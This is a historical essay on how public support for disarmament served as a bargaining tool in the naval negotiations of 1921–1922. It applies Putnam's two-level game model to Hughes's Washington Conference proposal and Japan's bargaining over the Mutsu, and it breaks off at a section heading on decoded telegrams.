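# Public Support for Disarmament as a Bargaining Tool in Interwar Naval Diplomacy

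## How public opinion can serve a negotiator

Between 1921 and 1930 the governments of the United States, Britain and Japan negotiated limits on the size of their navies. Many of their citizens were tired of war and of paying for warships, and called for disarmament. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers sometimes gave way to that sentiment, and sometimes used it to put pressure on a rival government or to overcome opposition from their own admirals and legislators.

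### Three navies after 1918

Germany's defeat left three large navies, and their governments kept building warships to compete with one another. According to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), at the start of the 1920s American yards were building seven battleships and six battlecruisers, Japan had just launched the *Mutsu*, the world's largest battleship, and Britain had work under way on four very large ships. Japan planned to go further, with an "8-8 fleet" of eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers, described in Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018).

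The First World War had weakened Britain's economy, and labour unrest made it unlikely that any cabinet would find more money for the fleet. In Tokyo, the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, wanted to cut the armed services' budgets and spend more on education and infrastructure, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The United States could best afford a naval race, and President Woodrow Wilson had called for "incomparably the greatest navy in the world". Wilson told Americans that they had to either join the League of Nations, the new international body for keeping the peace, or arm themselves for a world heading towards another war. Senator William Borah of Idaho, who had fought hard against the League, set out to show that the country could avoid both. His resolution calling on the president to invite Britain and Japan to a naval conference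 passed Congress overwhelmingly.

The war had also discredited secret diplomacy. Russia's Bolshevik government published the Allies' secret treaties in 1917, and Wilson made open covenants the first of his Fourteen Points, the American peace programme of January 1918. A negotiator could now expect press coverage, and could use it to bypass the other delegates and address the public.

The naval talks mainly concerned a few types of ship. Capital ships are battleships and battlecruisers, which carry the heaviest guns; battlecruisers have less armour but more speed. Cruisers are smaller and faster, and navies used them for scouting and protecting trade. The treaty signed at Washington in February 1922 limited capital ships and aircraft carriers but not the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Washington Naval Treaty*). Cruisers were then the main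 subject of dispute from 1927 to 1930.

Negotiators expressed the relative size of fleets as a ratio, usually of total tonnage. A ratio of 5:5:3 allowed Japan 300,000 tons of capital ships for every 500,000 allowed to the United States and to Britain. Parity meant equality between the American and British navies. A few percentage points mattered because Japanese planners calculated that they needed at least 70 percent of the American fleet's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, near their own bases. American planners made much the same calculation and therefore wanted to hold Japan to 60 percent, as 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) explains. Delegates could also disagree about what to count. Japan's delegation at first put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5, far from 5:5:3.

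### Putnam's two tables

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described a negotiating leader as a player at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at one, and domestic party figures, legislators, government agencies and interest groups sit at the other. A sensible move at one table may be ruinous at the other. The leader cannot promise different things at each table for long, because the country must eventually either scrap a battleship or keep it.

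Putnam calls the bargaining between negotiators Level I and the separate discussion inside each country Level II. In practice the two overlap. Negotiators consult at home before they travel, and a delegation that expects rejection may drop a proposal before anyone votes on it. Ratification links the two levels. Putnam uses the word broadly, for any domestic decision needed to put an agreement into effect. The two-thirds vote of the US Senate is a formal example, but trade unions can also refuse to ratify by withholding their cooperation from an austerity programme that their government has agreed with foreign lenders. Ratification does not have to be democratic. One of Putnam's examples is Japan in 1930, where the prevailing reading of the constitution gave the military a special role in ratifying the London naval treaty.

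Ratifiers can only accept or reject an agreement, because any amendment needs the other side's approval and reopens bargaining. They therefore compare the agreement on offer with having no agreement, even if they can imagine a better one. A country's win-set is the set of all international agreements its ratifiers would accept. It is larger when ratifiers fear a failure to agree, for instance because they cannot afford an arms race, and smaller when failure would do them little harm or the rules require a larger majority.

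A negotiator's win-set is the range of deals that could win ratification at home. A deal has to lie inside every party's win-set, so larger win-sets make a deal more likely. But a negotiator with a large win-set has no good excuse for refusing a concession, and the others will push for it. One with a small win-set can truthfully say that the legislature would reject the concession. During the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, the American secretary of state reminded the Panamanians several times that sixty-seven senators would have to like the treaty. This works until the win-set becomes so small that it no longer overlaps the other side's, and the talks deadlock.

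A small win-set also increases the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a leader promises in good faith but ratification fails at home. Theorists of cooperation usually worry instead about governments that break promises because they benefit from cheating. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, and a leader who wants to renege has an incentive to blame the legislature. A negotiator who doubts that the other side can deliver will ask for more in return, or will feign doubt as a reason to ask for more.

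Pressure from one country can also affect domestic politics in another, which Putnam calls reverberation. A message from abroad may change minds or encourage a minority that was losing the argument. It may also cause a backlash, or negative reverberation. Putnam thinks backlash is less common, mainly because governments tend to keep quiet when they expect it. He thinks it is more likely when the audience regards the source as an adversary.

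Until late in the article, Putnam treats the leader as a mere agent who wants whatever the ratifiers will pass. He then allows that leaders want popularity, hold their own views about the national interest, and sometimes use a foreign negotiation to get a policy that they could not get at home. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to extra fiscal stimulus that he privately favoured, while pretending to the end to be reluctant. American officials sometimes invited foreign negotiators to press Washington harder over its oil imports. Because leaders have their own aims, either one can also veto a deal that the ratifiers on both sides would accept.

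On some issues, Putnam argues, hawks and doves want the same things and differ only over how hard to push for them. He puts the American-Soviet arms talks of the 1970s in this group. On other issues, people at home want opposite things, and Putnam expects more room for agreement because a negotiator may find silent allies at the opponent's domestic table. The naval talks of the 1920s look closer to this second pattern, although they also concerned arms. A taxpayer might want fewer ships altogether while an admiral wanted more, and a British taxpayer might welcome American pressure on the Admiralty.

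### A worked example

Invented figures make the effects of publicity easier to see. Suppose Countries A and B are negotiating the size of B's smaller fleet as a percentage of A's. A's ratifiers want a low figure and will accept no more than 68 percent, while B's want a high one and will accept no less than 62 percent. Any figure from 62 to 68 percent can pass in both countries. Equally skilled negotiators might settle in the middle, at 65 percent.

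| What happens | B's minimum | A's maximum | Ratifiable range | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No publicity | 62 | 68 | 62 to 68 | 65 |
| B's leader publicizes the cost of the race at home | 58 | 68 | 58 to 68 | 63 |
| B's leader instead pledges in public to refuse anything under 66 | 66 | 68 | 66 to 68 | 67 |
| The same pledge, while A's peace movement softens A's legislators | 66 | 72 | 66 to 72 | 69 |
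| B's public takes up the cause and insists on 70 | 70 | 68 | none | none |
| B's leader appeals to A's public and offends it | 62 | 60 | none | none |

When B's leader campaigns on the cost of battleships, the range widens from six points to ten and a breakdown becomes less likely, but B's position weakens because A's negotiator can now hold out for 58. A public pledge cuts off the lower part of the range, which makes a breakdown more likely but moves the likely settlement two points in B's favour. If A's own citizens are also pressing for a treaty, the range returns to its original six points but sits four points higher, which is the best result for B in the table.

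Nobody wanted a breakdown in the last two rows. B's leader may have meant 66 as a bargaining position, but voters then treated a higher number as a point of national honour. Or A's citizens may have seen the appeal to them as interference, and their legislators took a harder line. Either way, the win-sets are now two points apart. A leader's veto can also prevent a deal. If B's ratifiers would accept 62 but its prime minister personally refuses anything below 69, there is no deal in the first row either.

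Real negotiators rarely know where the limits lie, so the arithmetic makes them look better informed than they are. Putnam found that the governments at Bonn were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics.

### Four uses of peace sentiment

A leader can use a public's wish for peace to overrule hardliners, the officials, officers and legislators who oppose naval limits or the concessions needed to get them. Naval officers had a serious argument that the size of a fleet should depend on the threats it faces, not on budgets and domestic politics, as the historian Ernest May writes in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer. Admirals do not stand for election, so a public campaign influences them indirectly, through the legislators who approve naval spending and the ministers who need votes. The campaign makes failure more damaging for the people who must ratify an agreement, which lowers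 B's minimum on the number line.

A leader can instead tie his own hands by making concessions damaging to himself, for example through a public pledge, in order to bargain harder. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that a commitment becomes believable when the person making it can no longer back out, or would suffer badly for doing so. Reiter thinks that leaders avoid the tactic because they want to stay free to keep out of the wrong war. The argument concerns threats of war, and most of the evidence comes from the Cold War. A prime minister who pledges a fleet ratio risks a failed conference, which is far less serious than a war, so naval negotiators had less reason to avoid the tactic. Reiter's argument is still a good reason to check their pledges for loopholes.

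Third, a negotiator can appeal to a rival's public, hoping that voters or newspapers will press their government to concede more. Putnam expects such appeals to work best between countries with close relations, and less often on military matters than on economic ones. On that reasoning, an American appeal was more likely to succeed with the British public than with the Japanese public, though it could fail with either.

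Finally, a leader can make an offer so that other governments take the blame for refusing it. Before the Washington conference, President Warren Harding and Henry Cabot Lodge, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, discussed over dinner whether to open with a general offer of limitation. Lodge did "not for a moment believe" that Japan or Britain would accept, but a refusal would make them responsible for the failure. According to The National Interest, it would also let Harding regain the initiative at home and push the naval building programme through Congress. Because such an offer can help the leader who makes it whether or not others accept, his sincerity is very hard to judge from the offer alone.

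These uses can conflict. A leader who rallies public support for disarmament to overcome the admirals' opposition also shows the rival delegation that he needs a treaty. Putnam suggests that the negotiator try to convince the other side that the proposed deal is sure to pass but that one slightly better for them would probably fail. President Jimmy Carter did something like this in 1978, when he convinced Schmidt that Congress and the voters would not accept freeing American oil prices at once but would tolerate it by 1981. Public speeches are poorly suited to this because voters at home and negotiators abroad hear the same message.

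### Wilson's appeal to the country

Negotiators can effectively show commitment by rallying their own constituents, and Putnam gives the examples of a strike vote and of politicians' talk about a "missile gap". But people who have heard for months that a certain ratio is the least the nation can accept may still think so after the negotiator has settled for less, and Putnam warns that the change in their attitudes may be irreversible. A leader who prepares the country for concessions avoids this problem but can no longer look implacable abroad. Publicity also draws new groups into the dispute, often people who would lose little if the talks failed. Putnam gives this as one reason why most professional diplomats value secrecy.

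Wilson took the opposite approach in 1919. The Treaty of Versailles, which ended the war with Germany and created the League, needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where Republicans held a majority. The University of Groningen's *Isolationism Follows Peace* points out that Wilson had taken no leading Republican to the Paris peace conference. Some senators, the "Mild Reservationists", wanted changes to the text before they would decide. According to Century Ireland, Wilson rejected every proposed change and left Washington by train on 3 September to win over the public instead, covering 8,000 miles in twenty-two days.

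Wilson used the early stops to try to reach the senators who would vote on the treaty through the people who elected them. Centennial Countdown (2020) lists Columbus, in Harding's home state of Ohio; then Indianapolis, in a state with two Republican senators; then two cities in Missouri, whose senator James Reed was the treaty's most outspoken Democratic opponent. Late in September Wilson collapsed at Pueblo, Colorado, and on 2 October he had a severe stroke. The Senate rejected the treaty for the last time in March 1920.

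Putnam, drawing on the historian Thomas Bailey, argues that Wilson vetoed a treaty that could have been ratified, a harsher judgment than the natural conclusion that he failed to persuade the public. In this reading, perhaps 80 percent of both the public and the Senate would have accepted the treaty with certain reservations, and Britain and France would have accepted the reservations too. Wilson refused, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." The figure for the public can only be an informed guess, but support in the Senate could be counted.

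The tour only partly illustrates Putnam's warning. Wilson hardened against a compromise, but there is little sign that the crowds did. Campaigning for the whole treaty left him no graceful way to accept only part of it, and the senators whose votes he needed were not campaigning with him. Some leaders of the next naval negotiation had seen this at close range, including Harding, who sat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1919. The encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Conference* records that when the conference opened two years later, the American delegation included both Lodge and the Democratic senator Oscar Underwood. Two of the senators who would vote on any treaty therefore helped negotiate it.

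### When opinion binds, and who carries it

Wilson's experience raises the question of when a public can constrain a negotiator. Trumbore (1998), in *Public Opinion as a Domestic Constraint in International Negotiations*, argues that this depends on how far the public's preferences differ from those of decision-makers and other domestic groups, how intense the issue is, and what power the public has to ratify an agreement. Trumbore found that in the Anglo-Irish negotiations over Northern Ireland, public opinion constrained the negotiators when people could ratify an agreement directly. When their power was only indirect, the intensity of the issue played a critical part.

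Voters in the United States, Britain and Japan could not ratify a naval treaty directly, so if Trumbore's finding carries over to the 1920s, opinion should have bound governments mainly where people felt strongly. They felt strongly about war and taxes, but probably few cared about the calibre of a cruiser's guns. A public might well have forced its government to attend a conference and then left the technical terms to the delegates. Public opinion also need not always have favoured agreement. Mor (1997), in *Peace Initiatives and Public Opinion*, treats it as a possible trigger for accommodation with a rival in some domestic settings and a constraint on it in others.

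Putnam's model also makes the leader the only link between the two tables. Knopf (1993), in *Beyond two-level games*, objects that other people also have contacts across borders, and sorts these contacts into three kinds. Transnational ties join private groups in different countries, such as two peace societies. Transgovernmental ties join officials of different governments, as when one government quietly helps a faction inside another. Cross-level ties join a government with citizens or politicians abroad. Knopf also adds a third level for allies, whose wishes a government must weigh along with those of its opponent and its own people.

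Knopf's case is the American-Soviet negotiation over intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s. European protesters put pressure on their own governments, which then pressed Washington. Knopf argues that the protests also directly strengthened certain positions in debates inside the Reagan administration. Of twenty-three officials Knopf interviewed about domestic influences on American arms control policy, seventeen brought up these missile talks or European pressure unprompted. Putnam had already conceded much of the point, calling the neglect of alliances between domestic groups a considerable simplification. They disagree about how much the simplification matters. Knopf thinks that domestic groups can set the agenda for a negotiation, and a researcher who looks only at the leaders will tend to credit them with demands that others introduced.

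The criticism partly applies to the naval conferences. Private peace organizations already worked across borders. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, for example, which took that name in 1919, had sections in several countries. Britain also had something like Knopf's third level. Its treaty of alliance with Japan was due for renewal in 1921, and when the prime ministers of the Empire met in London that summer, their views of strategy were growing apart, according to Goldstein and Maurer. A British delegate therefore had to satisfy Canada and Australia as well as Parliament and the Admiralty.

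### Following and mobilizing

A leader follows public opinion if it determines his policy, and mobilizes it if he chooses the policy first and then builds support for it. Both kinds of leader will say that the people demand the policy, and their speeches may be identical, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

To tell whether a leader mobilized public demand or followed it, a historian can start with dates. If letters, diaries or cabinet minutes show a decision before the demand appeared, the leader was probably mobilizing. Harding looks like a follower on this test, at least over whether to hold a conference. He spoke for a big navy as a candidate, as president-elect and through his first hundred days in office, and The National Interest credits Congress's vote on Borah's resolution with forcing him to act. Dates can mislead, though, because a politician who acts in anticipation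 of a demand is also following it, even if the records show that he acted first.

Effort is a second kind of evidence. A leader would be unlikely to make time for speaking tours, briefings for friendly journalists and coordination with peace societies if the policy already had enough public support. It also matters what the leader is trying to change, since he may follow the public on the broad aim but work hard to win its support for a particular ratio or class of ship. The strongest evidence is what he does when the public turns against the policy or wants more of it than he does. If he gives way, he was following opinion, at least on that point. Wilson was clearly a mobilizer on all these counts. He settled on the treaty in Paris, crossed the country to promote it, and then refused the version that most people would apparently have accepted.

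Leaders do sometimes follow public opinion, even in military matters. Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, combined statistical analysis with case studies of American policy in the Cold War and found that protest against nuclear weapons contributed significantly to decisions to seek strategic arms control. We should not assume, then, that every leader who praised disarmament in the 1920s was manipulating the public.

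The lack of opinion polls weakens all these tests. George Gallup began regular national surveys in the United States only in 1935. Politicians of the 1920s judged public opinion from newspaper editorials, counts of letters and petitions, elections, votes in the legislature, and delegations from churches, unions and women's organizations. In the talks that led to the Belfast Agreement of 1998, negotiators could draw on systematic polling about the details of a settlement, which *The People's Peace Process* (Irwin, 1999) describes as a novel tool.

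Letters, petitions and newspapers were better evidence of how organized and strongly felt an opinion was than of how many people held it. A campaign with a good mailing list could send a minister many letters about an issue that most of the country was not thinking about. Leaders could also help produce the signs of public opinion that they later cited, by encouraging a sympathetic society to send a petition or a friendly editor to print a column. When a minister told a foreign delegation that the public would never accept a given ratio, the delegation had little besides the same newspapers with which to check the claim.

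## Hughes's public proposal at Washington, 1921

### Borah's resolution and Harding's invitation

In December 1920 Senator Borah introduced a resolution asking the American, British and Japanese governments to halve their naval building for five years. By the next spring he had reduced it to a request that the president invite the other two governments to a conference, and had attached it to the annual bill that funded the navy. The Senate voted for it by 74 to 0 in May 1921, and the House by 332 to 4 in June. Since the bill also paid for warships, members could support both warships and a conference. The votes committed nobody to a particular cut, but they made it very awkward for President Harding to do nothing.

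Members of Congress were hearing from many groups. Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994) names seven organizations that did much to promote a conference, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and the Federal Council of Churches. Businessmen hoped that a smaller navy would mean lower taxes. Some people also doubted that battleships were still worth the money, because the airman Billy Mitchell had just sunk an old German one with bombs. In *Peacemakers—Blessed and Otherwise* (1922), the journalist Ida Tarbell recalls hearing people on all sides predict that the conference would end war. She writes that their confidence alarmed the organizers, because the government was offering only to limit armaments.

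A member of the citizens' committee that advised the American delegation later suspected that the public demand for disarmament had come from abroad, but offered no evidence that British agents had created it. In remarks published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the member recalled that naval intelligence officers had warned in the winter of 1921 about British propaganda in the United States for smaller navies. British ministers did want a conference, and the head of the Admiralty had hinted to Washington that time was short, with the Japanese alliance coming up for renewal. American churches and taxpayers had their own reasons to support disarmament.

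Harding had wanted to build first and negotiate later from a stronger position. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, saw that more building would provoke other navies to build too, according to The National Interest's *The Boldness of Charles Evans Hughes*. On 7 July 1921 a New York newspaper correspondent reported that Harding had talked with Borah and promised to take up disarmament shortly, according to *To Ensure Pease* (Papers Past, New Zealand). Raza (2022), in *Reporting the Battle for Peace*, thinks that Harding wanted to outflank Borah and other independent-minded Republicans on the issue and to succeed at an international conference where Wilson had failed.

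Harding outmaneuvered Borah partly by making the conference larger. Borah had asked for naval talks among three governments. Harding also invited France and Italy, and added political disputes in the Pacific and the Far East to the agenda, which brought in China and three smaller powers with interests there. The longer agenda later gave the Americans other things to trade when the Japanese disliked the naval terms.

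The Japanese government hesitated to discuss the Far East at all. In a July telegram published by the U.S. State Department, Hughes suggested explaining the situation to the British foreign secretary. He noted that reporters already knew every other government had accepted, and that opinion would almost surely turn against Japan if it held back. Four months before the conference opened, Hughes was already using publicity to press Japan through Britain.

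### A deeper cut than the admirals wanted

Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice who had narrowly lost the 1916 presidential election, began by asking the navy what it could accept. The General Board, the senior officers who advised the navy secretary, hoped to finish the ships Congress had authorized in 1916 and 1918 and to reach parity with Britain at 820,000 tons of capital ships. It also wanted twice Japan's strength in cruisers and a ratio of 10:10:5 in the other classes, and it opposed dismantling any fortifications in the western Pacific. Such an agreement would have required the United States to keep building for years.

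Hughes accepted some of this advice and then stopped relying on the Board. According to Fanning, he turned to a small group of Assistant Secretary of the Navy Theodore Roosevelt Jr., Admiral Robert Coontz and Rear Admiral William Pratt. Coontz and Pratt were friendlier to Britain than most of the Board and less hostile to limitation. The plan Hughes took to the conference set a ceiling of 500,000 tons, almost two-fifths lower than the Board's. Hughes also kept other departments at a distance. When the secretaries of war and the navy invited him to send a representative to the board that coordinated the two services, he declined, saying that only he or his undersecretary could speak on national policy and that neither had the time.

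Only the delegates, the technical naval committee and two clerks knew the plan, according to the adviser whose remarks the U.S. Naval Institute published. If it had leaked, the General Board could have lobbied friendly congressmen before the conference met, and the British and Japanese delegations could have arrived with prepared objections.

Roosevelt wrote in his diary that Hughes considered a dramatic public opening the only workable way to get the American public behind the administration. Raza, who has studied the diary, describes two further aims. One was for an enthusiastic public to press the Senate to approve whatever the conference agreed, which would reassure foreign delegates who remembered its rejection of the Versailles treaty. The other was for people in other countries to press their own delegations to accept. Harding had followed public opinion in calling the conference,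 and Congress had asked for a meeting. But by the tests of dates and effort, Hughes was mobilizing opinion about the terms, since no one outside the small circle of planners had asked for this particular list of ships.

### The speech of 12 November

The conference opened on a Saturday in Memorial Continental Hall in Washington. The day before, the delegates had attended the burial at Arlington National Cemetery of an unidentified American soldier from the war. Harding spoke first and referred to the burial. He said the hundred million people of the United States "frankly want less of armament and none of war".

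Hughes began conventionally, with a history of earlier efforts. The peace conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 had produced resolutions recommending that governments study the limitation of armaments, but the arms race had continued. He said the time for investigations and reports had passed and competition in armament had to stop. The text in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921) then turns abruptly to a list of specific ships, including some that belonged to other governments. Naming those ships was startling because the other governments' delegates were present.

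| Capital ships | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships to give up | 15 (618,000 tons) | 4 (172,000 tons) | 7 (289,100 tons) |
| Older ships to scrap | 15 (227,740 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) |
| Total tonnage given up | 845,740 | 583,375 | 448,928 |
| Ships left | 18 (500,650 tons) | 22 (604,450 tons) | 10 (299,700 tons) |
| Later limit on tonnage | 500,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |

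Hughes's plan would eliminate 1,878,043 tons of capital ships. Newspapers reported that the three navies would lose 66 ships. That count omits four new British ships that builders had not yet started, but the tonnage includes them. Japan would also cancel eight ships that it had planned but not begun. None of the three governments would begin a new capital ship for at least ten years. After that, they could replace ships once they were twenty years old, with new ones of no more than 35,000 tons. Hughes proposed the same 5:5:3 ratio for submarines, for aircraft carriers, and for cruisers and destroyers together, and left France and Italy for later discussion.

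Nearly three-quarters of the American tonnage Hughes offered to scrap was still under construction. The United States had spent more than $330 million on these ships, and some were over 80 percent complete, so the offer was substantial. It would also end spending on them, which many voters would have counted as a gain. Most of the British tonnage in his proposal was old, and the Admiralty had already scrapped some of it.

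Hughes also used public expectations to decide the order of business. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, had said that the size of navies depended on political conditions and that he could not agree to disarm until the governments had settled their political disputes. Hughes said that it would be "most unfortunate" to disappoint the world's hopes by making the naval question wait. Putting ships first gave the audience the simplest and most popular item on the first day, before arguments began over railway concessions in China. Tarbell thought this order was illogical, since fleets were the effect of quarrels and not their cause.

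### The gallery and the newspapers

Nearly every member of Congress was in the audience, as were about four hundred journalists. When Hughes finished, the congressmen shouted for the leading foreign delegates to reply, and each in turn had to stand and speak. Tarbell compared the noise to a baseball game, with the politicians calling for Aristide Briand, the French prime minister, as they might have called for Babe Ruth. A shocked British delegate told her that this sort of thing was not done. The editor William Allen White called it the most intensely dramatic moment he had ever witnessed, according to *Washington Naval Conference*.

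Ever since the Senate rejected the Versailles treaty, foreign delegates had reason to fear involuntary defection by the United States, meaning that its government would sign an agreement and then fail to get it ratified. Senators' cheers for Hughes's proposal also gave the delegates some evidence that the Senate might support it, which Wilson never had to the same degree. But the cheering didn't commit senators to vote for a treaty, and they could support having fewer battleships and still object to the other terms, as several did the following March.

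Most newspapers were delighted. So many reporters called the speech a bombshell that the editors of one weekly complained about the word. An Associated Press report (University of Oregon Libraries, 1921) described the plan as going further than the most ardent advocate of disarmament had dared to hope. Briand praised Hughes for acting "à l'américaine", and American papers repeatedly printed the phrase, although the proposal did not include France. They gave less space to the more guarded answers of the British and Japanese delegates, whose consent Hughes needed.

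Raza also found dissent. The editors of *The Independent* could not understand why Hughes had left out aircraft, in their view the strongest weapon. The Communist weekly *The Toiler* pointed out that disarmament would put shipyard workers out of work, and treated the plan as a cover for American imperialism. In the *Chicago Defender*, a leading Black newspaper, A. L. Jackson praised the plan as simple enough for the man in the street to follow, and added that the powers were competing largely over territories where non-white people lived. A later cartoon in the same paper suggested that lynching would be a better subject for a conference. Raza relied mainly on large East Coast papers, so the enthusiasm in the sample is good evidence of what editors thought, but only indirect evidence of their readers' opinions.

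### The Advisory Committee

The government also arranged for a committee to represent the public. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state and one of the American delegates, suggested a group that would both monitor public opinion and influence it. Harding appointed twenty-one people, all of them white. Ten were current or former government or military officials, and four were women: Katherine Phillips Edson, Anna Bird, Alice Ames Winter and Eleanor Franklin Egan. According to Fanning, Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, was there to keep the politicians on the committee in line.

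The women's presence was new, and several foreign delegates asked Tarbell why women were sitting behind the American delegation. She called the four the country's "diplomatic pioneers". The committee represented many of the people who would have to live with a treaty, but Harding appointed no pacifists and hardly anyone from the peace societies that had campaigned for the conference.

Members followed the newspapers for the delegation and counted the letters and petitions that arrived. Their Committee on General Information wrote numbered summaries of the news, and by 9 December it had reached number 25, in which it complained about "good selling sensationalism". Hughes could learn very little from a petition to limit armaments about whether its signers would accept 60 percent for Japan.

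Two peace organizations, the Foreign Policy Association and the National Council for the Limitation of Armaments, later attacked the committee for rejecting views that differed from its own. Fanning concludes that it did what Hughes wanted by deflecting public criticism from him and keeping independent peace groups from interfering in the talks. The adviser writing for the U.S. Naval Institute recalled that the delegates made little use of the committee and that its members learned less about the negotiations than one might expect. This fits Fanning's view, since a committee could shield Hughes without influencing him. Hughes did use it openly in December, when he read out its unanimous report in favour of keeping submarines.

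Together, these arrangements suggest that Hughes was managing public opinion much more than following it. If the government had only wanted to know what the peace movement thought, it could have given the movement some seats.

### Reporters, and the fear of reporters

Hughes treated the press better than Wilson had at Paris. There, a limited number of reporters watched the full sessions from an adjoining room, most of them standing. At Washington they had seats at the full sessions, and officials gave them transcripts of the other large meetings soon afterward. But only seven of the fifty-nine official sessions were open. After making his offer in public, Hughes negotiated over it mostly in private, and small groups of delegates did much of the real bargaining.

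In March 1922 a group of Washington correspondents gave Hughes a pair of scissors, in reference to the Gordian knot. In thanking them, he said his most difficult task had been to keep "the proper contact" with public opinion without arousing suspicion or revealing secrets. He was being courteous to people whose goodwill he still needed, so his remark makes the relationship sound easier than it was.

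Roosevelt wrote in his private diary that he was disturbed, after the second full session, to find newspapers reading meanings into the British and Japanese speeches that he knew were not there. Raza also cites two entries in which Roosevelt attributed American decisions to public opinion. One concerned the form of the Four-Power Treaty on the Pacific. In the other, he wrote that the Americans had refused a British request to adjust the tonnage ratio for the way Britain designed its ships because of how the public would react.

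The British request may have been reasonable, since two navies can build ships of equal fighting value at different weights. But millions of people had read that the numbers were 500,000, 500,000 and 300,000, and the delegates would have had trouble explaining an adjustment for design. Hughes had publicly committed himself to the ratio, which helped him when foreign delegates asked for changes but also stopped him from making small corrections that might have been harmless.

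### The American navy and the British government

The speech had its clearest effect on American admirals. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Ernest May writes that the proposal and its instant popularity surprised the admirals at the conference and left them powerless. Hughes had made the offer public before they could organize, so any officer who opposed it was opposing a popular policy of his own government.

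Most naval officers disliked the result. Captain Dudley Knox argued in the *Baltimore Sun*, in the Naval Institute's *Proceedings* and in a book, *The Eclipse of American Sea Power* (1922), that the United States had given up the means to defend the Philippines while Japan had given up nothing comparable. Captain Frank Schofield, who had written much of the General Board's advice to Hughes, made the same argument. Fanning thinks they were right about the strategy, but adds that Hughes and Harding probably knew Americans would never pay to defend the islands. Pratt accepted the technical objections but thought better relations with Japan mattered more.

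The Board kept some influence over matters that the public did not follow. When the delegates could not agree on total tonnage for cruisers, Hughes followed the Board's advice and proposed limiting each ship to 10,000 tons and its guns to eight inches. This left the number of cruisers unlimited, which few newspaper readers would have noticed.

The evidence that publicity moved the British government is weaker. Lloyd George had little interest in disarmament, and Fanning finds no strong public desire for it in Britain, where the largest peace group concentrated on the League of Nations. But the cabinet wanted to save money, and Lloyd George gave considerable freedom to the head of the delegation, the former prime minister Arthur Balfour. The terms also suited Britain, since the Admiralty had announced in March 1920 that it would be content with a navy equal to the next largest, and Hughes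 was offering that. His critic on the Advisory Committee took his word that he had made no deal with the British beforehand, but thought he must have known they would welcome his proposal for battleships.

The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* shows how warmly at least part of the London press received Hughes's proposal. The editors called the terms fair, looked forward to relief for the British taxpayer, and cared even more about friendship between Britain and the United States. They also correctly predicted that Japan would ask for compensation. The American plan's popularity achieved much less on cruisers and destroyers, which the Admiralty believed it needed in large numbers. After the French insisted on a large submarine fleet, the British refused to limit the surface ships that hunted submarines. Publicity seems to have made it easier for British ministers to do something they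 already wanted to do, but there is little sign that it made them do anything else.

### Kato and the *Mutsu*

The Japanese delegation, led by the navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, had more to object to. Hara Kei, the prime minister who had agreed to send Kato, had hoped the conference would help him control the armed services, but an assassin killed Hara on 4 November, eight days before it opened. Hara had also faced a campaign for naval talks, led by the politician Ozaki Yukio, in the press and in the Diet, Japan's parliament. Hughes could therefore hope for some support in Tokyo, though probably not much from the navy.

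According to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Kato soon answered through the press, which printed what appeared to be an official statement from him asking for slightly more than 60 percent in general tonnage and near equality in strictly defensive ships. Hughes responded privately, telling his ambassador in Tokyo, Charles Warren, to do his utmost to dissuade the Japanese government from insisting on a change in the ratio.

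On 2 December Kato met Hughes and Balfour. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records extracts from the British minutes of their talks, which an American diplomat read out at a meeting in 1936. Kato said that he himself believed Japan was entitled to 70 percent but did not want to argue about it on technical grounds. He spoke instead about the *Mutsu*, the battleship that Hughes wanted to scrap as unfinished. She had been practically complete for months, had steamed under her own power, and had entered commission two days earlier. Some of the money for her had come from public collections. Kato said that scrapping her would be very unwelcome to the Japanese public, and asked how he could justify it to his own people if he also gave way on the ratio.

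Kato was in effect claiming that his win-set was small, and he explained what would enlarge it. News that the United States was building fortifications on its Pacific islands always alarmed people in Japan, so he asked for a promise to build no more in Guam, the Philippines or Hawaii. Japan would make a similar promise for Formosa, the Pescadores and Oshima. He said that even then he would have considerable difficulty accepting 60 percent.

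Hughes, too, cited public opinion at home. He told Kato that the views of American naval and military men also tended to reach Congress and the press, and that the American people would probably refuse to give up the right to fortify their own possessions. As an alternative, he suggested that either country could fortify its islands after giving notice, and that the other could then cancel the whole naval agreement. Both men made concessions within two weeks of telling each other that public opinion prevented them from doing so.

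Japan accepted the 60 percent ratio and got a ban on new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, though the ban did not cover Hawaii. It also kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped the older *Settsu* instead. A press report in Papers Past's *Disarmament* announced American consent in mid-December. Another report in Papers Past explained that Britain and the United States would then need ships of equal power, so the United States finished two more battleships and Britain gained the right to build two new ones. Both navies gave up older ships in return. The long-term limits rose from 500,000 to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan, which kept the ratio Hughes had proposed.

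The adviser writing for the U.S. Naval Institute blamed the public opening for the concession on fortifications. Hughes had presented a complete plan and kept nothing back to trade, and the Republicans badly needed an international success to set against Wilson's failure. He therefore had to offer Japan something outside the plan to get its signature. The adviser thought he conceded far too much, because a ban on fortified American bases near Japan undid much of the advantage of the 5:3 ratio. This is a serious criticism, though it assumes that the United States would otherwise have built the bases.

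### Decoded telegrams

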